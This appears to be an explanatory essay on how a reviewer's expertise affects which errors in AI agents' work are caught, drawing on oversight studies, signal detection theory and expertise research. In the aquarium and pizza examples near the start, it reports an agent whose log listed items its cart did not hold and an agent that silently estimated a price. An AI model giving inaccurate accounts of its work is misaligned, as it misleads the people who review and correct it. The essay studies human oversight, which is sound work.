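# How a reviewer's expertise affects which AI agent errors are caught

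## What it means to catch an error in an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task with many steps. It returns a finished product, which might be a price comparison, an analysis of company data or a set of edits to a contract. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject that product, and is very often also the person who requested it.

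Agents make errors that the finished look of their work tends to hide. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a simulation in which models edited real documents from many professions over 20 rounds. Even the strongest models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of a document's content. According to the same paper, people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to review the changes. The role of expertise is harder to understand than that of time, because people disagree about which kind of knowledge a reviewer needs and how much it helps.

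Research on catching errors in agents' work is new. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways delegation fails, defines a delegated agent as one that acts on a user's behalf with that user's expectations at stake. Of the 214 items in the collection, 20 fit that definition, while 146 concern language models with no user involved. Evidence about reviewers therefore often has to come from simpler settings, in which a machine makes one suggestion and a person accepts or rejects it.

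### From request to acceptance

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times a year.

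The agent proposed a plan, which the user could edit, and then worked through it, opening pages and reading prices. Meanwhile, the user could watch the browser, take it over or read a running log of the steps, known as a trace. The agent had to ask for approval before any action it could not undo. At the end, it gave an answer with a summary of the process, and the user accepted the answer or tried again.

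Errors can enter through the request, the agent's work, or its account of that work. A request about a family's aquarium visit did not mention whether they lived in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, or which days they would visit, although prices vary by day. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Ten of the twelve answers were incorrect. In another task, a pizza order, the agent's log listed three added items when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log.

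The chances to notice an error are spread just as unevenly. Only two participants realised that the agent had used the price for non-residents, one because the system raised the issue and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when the answer seemed odd. Reviewers who work this way miss an error that produces a plausible number, unless they know enough to doubt it. A parent who had recently bought a child's ticket there would have had a better chance of noticing the wrong price.

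### What the reviewer brings

That parent has a little domain expertise, which is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the task, as distinct from familiarity with AI. Domain expertise includes production skill, the ability to do the task oneself, and verification skill, the ability to tell whether finished work is right and to find what is wrong with it. Most of the disagreement about reviewers is over how closely these two skills depend on each other.

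Nearly everyone, including the participants, has the production skill for the aquarium question, since it takes a price list and some multiplication. To catch the error, the participants needed the habit of asking where each figure came from. In other work, the ability to do the task and the ability to check it seem more closely linked. Someone who could never prepare a company's tax return can still check that the income line matches the bank statements, but is unlikely to notice that the agent left out an allowance, because nothing on the return shows that it is missing.

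A reviewer may also know where and how AI systems tend to go wrong, whatever the subject. Someone who has learned that agents fill gaps with estimates would first check whether a price was estimated. Organisations can assign this knowledge and domain expertise to different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) outlines a hospital arrangement in which a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses from an AI-assisted process, while clinical safety officers watch the AI tool for drift, a gradual change in how well it performs. Auditing the diagnoses requires skill in reading scans, while watching for drift requires knowledge of how such tools get worse over time.

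### How experimenters measure expertise

Experimenters measure expertise by years of experience, job title, self-rating or a test. These measures can disagree because each captures something different. Years of experience reflect exposure, but a person can spend ten years in a role without often doing the task in question. A job title shows what an employer hired someone to do. Self-ratings depend on how well people judge their own ability, which is awkward in research about judgement. A test comes closest to measuring skill, although a test of production skill gives only indirect evidence of verification skill.

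Job title and measured skill did not always match in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study that observed 20 professionals using the same agent on a data-science task. The researchers recruited five people from each of four job roles and scored everyone on a questionnaire about data-science skills. In the participant table, two product managers scored higher than four of the five data scientists, and a senior software engineer with more than ten years in the role scored slightly below the group's average. Ma and colleagues therefore sorted people into experts and novices by score rather than job title. However, a quarter of the questionnaire's 28 items are about how often the person uses AI for a given skill, so the score mixes domain expertise with familiarity with AI.

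The same researchers also tested verification skill directly by asking participants to criticise a flawed analysis without AI help. They caution that they could not validate this exercise as a proxy for how people review work they have delegated.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags. Calculating it requires knowing where all the errors are, so experimenters often add errors on purpose, known as seeded errors. They can then count catches exactly, but seeded errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an agent makes on its own.

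A catch rate is misleading on its own because it leaves out false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flags. If 10 of 100 items contain an error, a reviewer who flags all 100 catches every error but also wrongly flags all 90 sound items, and so hasn't distinguished sound work from faulty work.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
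| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Errors flagged, out of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Sound items flagged, out of 90 | 9 | 36 |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | 47% | 18% |

The two reviewers have the same catch rate, but four out of five of Reviewer B's flags are false alarms, so whoever has to follow them up will probably soon stop.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to studies of perception, gives a way to express the difference. Each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look innocent and some sound work looks strange. The reviewer flags whatever passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the threshold raises the catch rate and the false alarm rate together. Only a reviewer who separates the two groups better can raise one while reducing the other,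 and the theory's name for that ability is sensitivity. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the catch rate itself, which is a different thing.)

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work. For Reviewer A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.1. For Reviewer B, z(0.40) is −0.25, and d′ is about 1.1. If Reviewer B flagged only 10% of sound work, as Reviewer A does, the same d′ would give a catch rate of roughly 43%.

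The threshold also has a measure, c, which is the negative of the average of the two z values. It is 0.22 for Reviewer A, who leans slightly towards letting things pass, and −0.29 for Reviewer B, who leans towards flagging them.

This separation affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The inspectors usually see as well as before but are less ready to call something faulty, so remedies aimed at failing perception would not work. Radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently differed partly in their thresholds, and were later told to read all images with a low threshold and then re-read the positive ones with a high one.

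The formula assumes that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound items. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether this is true. The formula also fails at rates of 0 or 1. A reviewer who catches four out of four seeded errors has a catch rate of 1, whose z value is infinite, so analysts conventionally substitute a slightly lower rate. With so few errors, the result depends considerably on the rate they substitute.

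A false alarm rate is harder to calculate for agent work than for the X-rays. It requires a count of sound items, and in a finished report it is hard to say what one item is, because a paragraph may hold one claim or nine. Errors can also be hard to define. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to people who oversee AI, and point out that measuring how well they detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Similarly, in the aquarium example, prices varied by day, so the three participants who noticed the invented youth price each wanted a different correction (the average, the highest or the weekend price).

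### When the machine has already given its answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. One criticism of human oversight listed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is that people may rely too much on automated outputs and so fail to detect the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the bias first raises the reviewer's threshold for flagging an error. A reviewer who stops looking closely will also lose sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

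Leaning towards accepting AI advice can be reasonable. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral threshold works best when the person and the machine are about equally accurate, and accepting more advice improves results when the machine is more accurate. Accepting more can do harm when the person is more accurate, as an organisation presumably hopes an expert reviewer will be.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured sensitivity and threshold separately. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from a system that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups, but people who saw recommendations had a lower threshold, meaning they needed less evidence to declare a theme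 present. Those who only explored the evidence had thresholds close to those of people who worked alone.

Knowledge of the task was associated with higher sensitivity and had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. That is a broad conclusion to draw from members of the public doing word puzzles, and a direct comparison of how far a recommendation moved each group would support it better. Still, the result raises the possibility that expertise improves a reviewer's ability to detect errors without changing their willingness to go along with the machine.

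### Noticing, locating and acting

In everyday speech, "catching" an error can mean noticing it, locating it or acting on it. A reviewer notices an error when they suspect that something is wrong, and locates it when they can point to the faulty step or claim. Acting on it means rejecting the work, repairing it or sending it back with an instruction that will fix it.

Some of the aquarium participants failed at each of these steps. Of the six whose agent estimated the youth price, three noticed and could name the fault, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust the result anyway.

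Experiments differ in what they count as catching an error. In a follow-up study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people completed agent runs and asked whether the output was correct, allowing "insufficient information" as an answer, and then asked why. The verdict alone measures whether a person noticed a problem, while the explanation shows whether they found the actual fault. Without the explanation, a reviewer who rejects the work for a mistaken reason is counted as catching the error, even though they then send the agent off to change something that was fine.

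Acting on an error also depends on conditions outside the reviewer's mind. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as both monitoring and intervening, and argue that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting and fixing errors in agents that check their own work. The ten agents tested gave error signals that were right about 93% of the time, but they repaired only about half of the faulty solutions that their checks had correctly exposed. An experiment that measures only whether reviewers notice errors can therefore overstate how much they improve the final product.

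### Three views of the reviewer's expertise

One view is that reviewers must be able to do a task to judge it, because the skill of checking work develops from the skill of producing it. On this view, a reviewer who has never done the task cannot tell what is missing.

Others hold that expertise protects against missed errors less than people assume, because experts are busy and fall into automation bias like anyone else. Experience can also create expectation-driven blind spots, where reviewers miss an error because they are looking for something else.

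A third view is that checking work is a separate skill from doing it. If so, some good practitioners will be poor reviewers, and people who can't do the work themselves could learn to review it well, perhaps helped by knowledge of how AI fails.

These views differ on questions that experiments can address, including whether experienced reviewers resist wrong suggestions better than beginners, whether any advantage survives when an agent has done the whole task, and whether AI errors resemble those that experts have learned to look for. Novices may gain most from AI in the work they are least able to check. Over time, people may also lose a skill through lack of practice, or never acquire it because AI did the work that would have built it. Both should weaken reviewers as delegation spreads if judging work depends on being able to do it, but if checking is a separate skill, training and better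 tools might make up the difference.

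## The view that judging work requires being able to do it

The case for this view rests mostly on psychological research that began long before AI agents. Psychologists studied what a skilled person sees in a chess position or a physics problem that a beginner does not. They concluded that practice builds a store of familiar patterns, which experts use to interpret new material. If so, a reviewer who has never done the work lacks these patterns and may not see any difference between a sound product and a faulty one.

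### Chunks on a chessboard

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt the position from memory on an empty one. The first positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On average, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four.

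Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions. The master's better memory was therefore limited to positions that made sense as chess.

Chase and Simon explained this by chunking. People can hold only about five things in mind at once, but for a master one "thing" can be a group of four or five related pieces. The timing of the players' placements supported their explanation. Pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other often defended one another, stood side by side or formed a chain of pawns. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related little more often than by chance.

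The result for random boards needed a small correction. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, combined many such experiments and found that stronger players keep a slight advantage even there. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, the likely reason is that a few small meaningful groups of pieces survive the scattering by chance, and experts recognize them. This fits the chunking account quite well.

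Three players are a very small sample, and remembering a position is a different task from judging one. The master came closest to reviewing when he said afterwards that he had been troubled by positions that looked "unreasonable", though nobody had asked him to assess the play. Some of the positions did come from games between players below master strength. A beginner would have had no grounds for the same complaint, because most positions look equally strange to a beginner.

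### Schemas in physics problems

Chunking explains how an expert takes in a situation quickly. A reviewer also needs to know what ought to be there. This comes from a schema, psychologists' term for an organised body of knowledge about one type of situation, including its usual features and what to do about them.

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned similar objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that the same law would solve, such as the conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. The doctoral students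 also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

A further experiment separated sorting by objects from sorting by laws, using problems that involved the same objects but needed different laws. One novice labelled a pair of problems "Conservation of Energy" because the text was about energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A reviewer who goes by vocabulary could similarly accept an agent's wrong method.

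Chi and colleagues also asked people to say all they could about inclined planes. A novice listed the angle, the mass of the block, its height and the friction. An expert began with the laws that might apply and the conditions under which each applies. When the researchers asked which features of a problem had led them to an approach, the experts cited facts that the text did not state, such as the absence of outside forces. Yet when other experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, both groups chose largely the same ones. Both had found the relevant text, but the experts could infer more from it. This suggests that pointing an untrained reviewer to the right paragraph of an agent's report will often not be enough.

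Experts and novices differ in degree. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts judged mostly by underlying principles, but superficial similarity between problems still clearly hurt their performance. Novices relied mainly on surface features, though they could also use principles.

### How an expert finds an error

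Together, these findings suggest how a practised reviewer goes from reading a piece of work to being sure it contains an error.

1. The reviewer recognises the situation. This can happen very early. One of the physicists whom Chi and colleagues recorded named a likely law after reading, on average, a fifth of each problem.
2. An expectation forms. On reading that a block falls from a certain height, the same physicist thought of the conservation of energy, which told her what to look for in the rest of the text, including a clear end state and no loss of energy along the way. For a reviewer, the expectation might be a rough size for a number, or a clause that contracts of this type always contain.
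3. A mismatch appears, because something is too large, in the wrong place or absent. The reviewer may sense this before being able to explain it. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a serious infection before the blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. Researchers later drew the cues out of them by going through specific cases, and some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.
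4. The reviewer searches for the cause, starting with whatever would most easily produce this particular mismatch. Kahneman and Klein report a similar economy among commanders at fires, who usually thought of a single plan and ran it through in their minds to see whether it would work.
5. The reviewer confirms the cause by checking that it accounts for the whole mismatch and that correcting it leaves the rest of the work consistent. If it does not, the search resumes.

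A reviewer uses the first three steps to notice an error and the other two to locate it. The sequence is an inference, because neither Chase and Simon nor Chi and colleagues watched anyone review finished work.

A novice can recognise a document as a prescription or a contract, but does not know precisely enough what it should contain to notice errors. Any number of about the usual length looks plausible, and the novice will not notice a missing clause. The novice can still judge surface features, such as whether the layout is tidy and the wording confident, but agents generally do well on both. Checking every item against an outside source would catch more, but may take as long as doing the task.

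### A dose with one zero too many

Suppose an agent drafts a prescription for a 20 kg child, for a drug dosed at 15 mg per kg of body weight. The correct dose is 15 × 20 = 300 mg, but the agent writes 3,000 mg.

A paediatric pharmacist who knows the drug and sees that the patient is a small child expects a dose of a few hundred milligrams. She immediately notices the figure of 3,000 mg, which would suit a patient of 200 kg. The wrong weight or the wrong drug might explain it, but the figure is exactly ten times too large, which suggests a misplaced zero, and she confirms this with one multiplication.

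A parent with no medical training sees a drug, a number and a unit in the usual order. Three thousand milligrams is three grams, less than a level teaspoon of sugar, so the dose doesn't look large by everyday standards. The parent could still catch the error as surely as the pharmacist did by looking up the dose per kilogram, weighing the child and multiplying. But the parent would also have to know that children's doses depend on weight, and have a reason to check this number among all the others in the document.

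Small changes to the example change who is likely to catch the error.

| Fault in the draft | What the pharmacist would probably notice | What the parent could still look up |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 mg, because of a misplaced zero | An amount far too large for a small child | The dose per kilogram, followed by a multiplication |
| 600 mg, because the agent used 30 mg per kg | Perhaps nothing at a glance, unless she remembers the exact rate | The dose per kilogram |
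| 300 mg, but the child weighs 12 kg | Nothing, unless she sees the child or a recorded age that doesn't fit | The child's weight, which gives 180 mg |
| 300 mg, but the child already takes another medicine with the same ingredient | That nobody has asked what else the child is taking | The ingredients of both medicines, if it occurs to the parent to compare them |

When the rate or the weight is wrong, a parent who checks every figure could do better than a pharmacist who glances at the page. The pharmacist has a clear advantage with the second medicine, because every figure in the draft is correct and the error is that no one asked a necessary question. The view is therefore strongest for omissions and for judgements with no written standard, and weakest where the correct answer is in a reference book and the reviewer knows to open it.

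### What programmers do when they look for a bug

Debugging gives a closer look at how experts search for and confirm an error. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, recorded 16 professional programmers as they thought aloud while repairing a program that printed sales reports. She had removed an instruction that reset a marker, so the report repeated certain numbers on lines where it should have left blanks. The programmers had the code, some of the input, and both the correct and the faulty output.

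The eight programmers she classed as experts took 15 minutes and 40 seconds on average, while the eight novices took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Five people, all novices, presented a wrong repair as the solution. Many of the 19 guesses that people voiced stayed close to the visible symptom. Nine were that the program failed to clear the printed line, a reasonable but wrong reading of the output. Only one person, an expert, named the marker as a possible cause.

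One novice pointed to the right instruction after about 13 and a half minutes, then needed another 25 to convince himself he was right. According to Vessey, he did not yet understand how the program worked, so he had nothing to test his answer against. Two other novices kept submitting changes and relied on the experimenter to tell them when one was correct. People who keep sending an agent's work back until it looks right have no experimenter to confirm that it is.

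These recordings also show that novices do have expectations. Vessey's novices stated more hypotheses than the experts did, and four of them settled on one early and were so sure of it that they failed to understand the program or to test their repair. The experts' first guesses were no better, but they were less committed to them and so remained open to new information. In a companion paper, subtitled *Situation-Based versus Model-Based Problem Solving*, Vessey describes the experts as responding to the data in the task, while the novices were constrained by their early ideas about the source of the error. A novice reviewer may well be suspicious of something, but probably of the wrong thing.

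Part of the difference in time between the two groups was built into the sorting, because Vessey classified the programmers using the same recordings. She classed them as experts if they moved smoothly through the program and as novices if they kept switching activity, going back to the start and jumping between sections, all of which people do when they struggle. The programmers' managers had rated them beforehand, mainly by time in the job. Under those ratings the gap was only about three minutes (20 minutes and 24 seconds against 23 minutes and 19 seconds), and the fastest programmer had two weeks' experience.

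The programmers in Vessey's experiment knew that the program contained a fault and had the correct output beside the faulty one, so they did not have to notice that something was wrong. A person reviewing an agent's work seldom has the right answer to compare it with. Vessey also did not measure how well the same people wrote programs, so her results show that some people are much better at finding faults, but not that skill in writing programs is the reason.

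A study of memory comes a little closer to that link. Freeman, in *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs*, compared six professional programmers, ten students and nine people who had never programmed. The professionals recalled items in significantly larger groups than the others, as chunking predicts for people who practise a craft. They did not differ significantly from the students in how much they recalled or how fast.

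### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Recognition depends on the quality of the patterns a person has learned. Kahneman, who studied how intuitive judgement often goes wrong, and Klein, who studied how well it serves people such as fire commanders, compared their evidence and agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are actually associated with a particular outcome, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice with good feedback.

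A burning building meets the first condition, since there are very likely early signs that it will collapse, and an experienced commander has seen enough fires to have learned them. A share price does not, because if public information could predict it, the price would already reflect that information, which leaves no pattern for a trader to learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein reach the same conclusion about long-term political forecasting, where experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

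Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A reviewer who has an agent redo whatever feels wrong, and never finds out whether the original was sound, risks a milder version of the same mistake, in which every rejection seems justified.

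Expertise can also be uneven within one profession. Auditors may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud, and physicians are experts in some diagnoses but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the normal case. The production skill that matters for a reviewer is therefore skill at the particular task the agent did, and an experienced accountant checking an agent's fraud report may have less of it than one would expect from her title.

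A reviewer may not know when her intuition is mistaken. Kahneman and Klein stress that skilled and mistaken intuitions feel the same to the person who has them, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) proposes, without new data, that experts do worse than novices on problems that only resemble the ones they know.

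These conditions help to explain why doing a task might matter so much for judging it. People who do a task themselves usually get frequent and fairly accurate feedback, such as when a program crashes or the client's lawyer sends a contract back. People who only read finished work find out much less often that they were wrong, particularly if nobody traces a missed error back to them. On this reasoning, doing the task is the most reliable way to learn the cues a reviewer needs, though not necessarily the only way.

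Kahneman and Klein also give examples that count against the stricter version of the view, since they suggest that people can judge some things they could not have produced. In one kind of word puzzle, the solver sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them. Few people quickly find the answer for "dive", "light" and "rocket", but nearly everyone sees that "sky" is right once they hear it. Similarly, grandmasters who could not find one of Bobby Fischer's ideas could recognise that it was sound when someone led them through it.

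A defender of the view could reply that in both cases people could see everything they needed for the judgement, either in the three words or on the board. An agent's report on which supplier to choose, by contrast, rarely mentions the suppliers the agent never considered. Recognising a right answer also differs from catching a wrong one, and the grandmasters were expert players.

### What the view predicts

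If judging work requires being able to do it, reviewers who are better at doing the work should catch more errors. They should catch more because they are better at telling errors from correct work (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms), not because they have a lower threshold for flagging.

The most direct test would be to score reviewers on a task, then have them review other people's or agents' versions of the same task with seeded errors. If the view is right, their scores should be a better predictor of how many errors they catch than their years of experience or job titles. The case of Vessey's two-week programmer suggests that they might be.

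The advantage should also vary with the kind of error, being large for omissions and for figures that only a practitioner would find odd, and small where anyone can look up the answer. It should shrink when the work no longer follows the patterns practitioners have learned, as the chess master's did on the random boards. A reviewer whose own skill declines should catch fewer errors, even if their title and confidence stay the same.

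The view would be seriously weakened if people who cannot do a task caught as many errors as people who can, at the same false alarm rate, on work that can't be checked against a reference book. Critics who judge a craft well without practising it are the obvious possible counterexamples.

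## The view that expertise protects less than it seems

An experienced reviewer works quickly because she already knows what a contract or a scan should contain. People who doubt that expertise protects much agree that experts build such expectations. But they argue that the expectations that help her catch some errors also create blind spots, because they draw her attention to one part of the work and away from the rest. Their view requires only that these blind spots fall in predictable places and that experts are mostly unaware of them, not that experts do worse than beginners.

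The evidence comes mainly from people who were searching images, choosing chess moves or reading programs, not from people checking an agent's work.

### Looking straight at a gorilla

People often fail to see an obvious object while their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked viewers to count a basketball team's passes, and many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

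Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, ran a similar test on specialists doing familiar work. They had 24 radiologists look for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer, in stacks of CT images. The last stack contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

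None of the untrained people who took the same test noticed the gorilla either, so the radiologists' training did them no harm here, but it gave less protection than one might expect. The test was also unfair in one respect, because a gorilla is not a medical finding. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists learn to detect problems other than the one they are looking for, and may have search strategies for them. A reviewer of an agent's report seldom has a comparable list of problems to look for. According to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, noticing one abnormality in an image can also make radiologists less likely to notice others. If this also happens with documents, one glaring mistake in an agent's report could make a reviewer less likely to notice a second.

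In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found a case where experts noticed less than novices. They compared 40 fingerprint analysts from Australian forensic agencies, who had about ten years' experience on average, with 40 novices. Each person decided whether six pairs of prints matched, and one print in the last pair contained the outline of a gorilla. The gorilla was a centimetre tall and near the edge for half the participants, and for the other half it covered nearly the whole print and looked like thickened ridges.

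Six of 20 experts and four of 20 novices noticed the small gorilla, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two of 20 experts noticed the large one, compared with nine of 20 novices, even though the experts spent about twice as long as the novices on the last pair.

The likely explanation is that analysts learn to ignore the thickness of ridges, which varies with how hard a finger presses. This habit probably helps them in their normal work. Across all six comparisons, the experts were right 93% of the time and the novices 69%. The experts never matched two prints from different sources, while the novices did so about a quarter of the time.

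The result has some weaknesses. The gap is not significant if one counts only people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked follow-up questions. The experts were also about twice as old, and inattentional blindness can increase with age. Robson and Tangen reply that age should have produced the same gap for the small gorilla, which it did not.

A similar habit could affect a lawyer who has learned that the standard clauses at the end of a contract rarely vary. She reads the rest more carefully as a result, but will probably miss a word that an agent has changed in those clauses.

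Experts who know where problems usually occur do not always look there first. Nodules are about one and a half times as common in the right lung as in the left, but *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found no evidence that this influenced where radiologists first directed their attention. A nodule that appeared briefly on one side did attract the radiologists' attention, even when it was irrelevant to their task, but it did not attract the attention of untrained people.

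### A good answer that hides a better one

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind and stops a person from finding a better one. Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that all needed the same method, more than 80% of participants kept using it on the next two, although a shorter method was available. On a further puzzle that the old method could not solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five puzzles.

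Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether this also happens to experts in their own field. They showed 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The players could win with the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which a player gives up the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. A less familiar sequence won in three moves.

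Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. The researchers also gave this second version to 24 weaker players and asked 12 strong players who knew both solutions to guess how each group of experts would do. Chess ratings have an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200, so the gaps between groups can be expressed in standard deviations.

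| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter win, smothered mate available | Found it, smothered mate removed | Strong players' guess for the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | Not needed | Not reported |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% | |
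| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% | |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% | |

With the familiar solution in view, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. The other groups of experts also performed like players three standard deviations weaker, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them. The groups were small, with only six International Masters, but the gap was about the same size in a second experiment with other experts and more ordinary positions.

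Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who found none searched for about as long as those who succeeded. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eyes of other Candidate Masters working on this problem. The players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate.

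A familiar solution can keep slowing chess players down after it stops working. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that players who had first seen a position where the smothered mate worked took 78 seconds to find the shorter win after that mate was no longer possible. Similar players who had not seen the first position took 37 seconds.

The strong players already knew the shorter solution when they made their guesses, and one said that no Master would miss it. A manager who reads an agent's report with the error already marked could be just as sure that a competent colleague would have caught it.

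One good reply to the chess evidence is that the strongest players were less affected. All six Grand Masters found the shorter win, in a median of seven seconds, even though they too had seen the smothered mate first. In the second experiment, Grand Masters and International Masters chose the best move 92% of the time on the four harder positions, compared with 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters. On an easier position, every expert found the best move. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that experts become more flexible as their skill rises. This is only partly reassuring, because few professions can staff their reviews with the equivalent of Grand Masters.

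The other reply is that missing a better move differs from accepting a bad one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave four positions to 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating). In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, which no expert chose and most novices avoided.

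An expert reviewer might therefore accept an adequate clause when a better one existed, but still reject one that would harm the client. However, a chess player can work out the damage from a blunder by looking a few moves ahead, while the damage from an error in an agent's report may depend on facts that are not in the report.

A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues suggests that expertise can also lead to false alarms. Twelve specialists in one line of chess play saw three positions. A well-known plan worked in the first. In the second, one piece stood on a different square, and specialists knew that the plan failed there. In the third, the piece was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. All 12 solved the first two positions, but only four, all Grand Masters, solved the third. Most of the others had considered the right plan and rejected it. A reviewer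 who did the same would reject sound work because it contained a familiar warning sign.

### Tasks on which beginners do better

The chess experts fell short of their own best, but in some other experiments experts have done worse than beginners. Adelson (1984), in *When Novices Surpass Experts*, had programmers study programs and then answer questions about them. Experts did better on questions about what a program did, but novices did better on questions about how it did it. The experts had remembered the purpose of the program but not the steps.

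Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, describes similar reversals. Radiologists remember unusual X-rays better than novices do, but are noticeably worse at recognising normal ones they have seen. People who know a subject well are more likely to believe they have read a sentence that the text only implied. Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, propose that this happens because experts infer that something was there, which usually helps them remember, but can then confuse the inference with what they saw.

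This complicates the claim that experts have their greatest advantage in catching omissions. A lawyer who knows that a contract needs a termination clause could finish reading one without it and think the clause was there. She is probably more likely to notice that an agent left it out if she looks for the clause than if she reads for the general sense. The memory experiments do not settle the question, because a reviewer can go back to the document.

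Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, studied programs that break the conventions experienced programmers rely on. They asked people to fill in a blank line in short programs. In one pair of programs, a variable named "max" held the largest number in the conventional version and the smallest in the other. Advanced programmers did much better than novices on conventional programs but lost most of this advantage on unconventional ones, often because they filled in what the convention led them to expect. A programmer reviewing an agent's code could make the same mistake by trusting a variable's name without checking what the code does with it.

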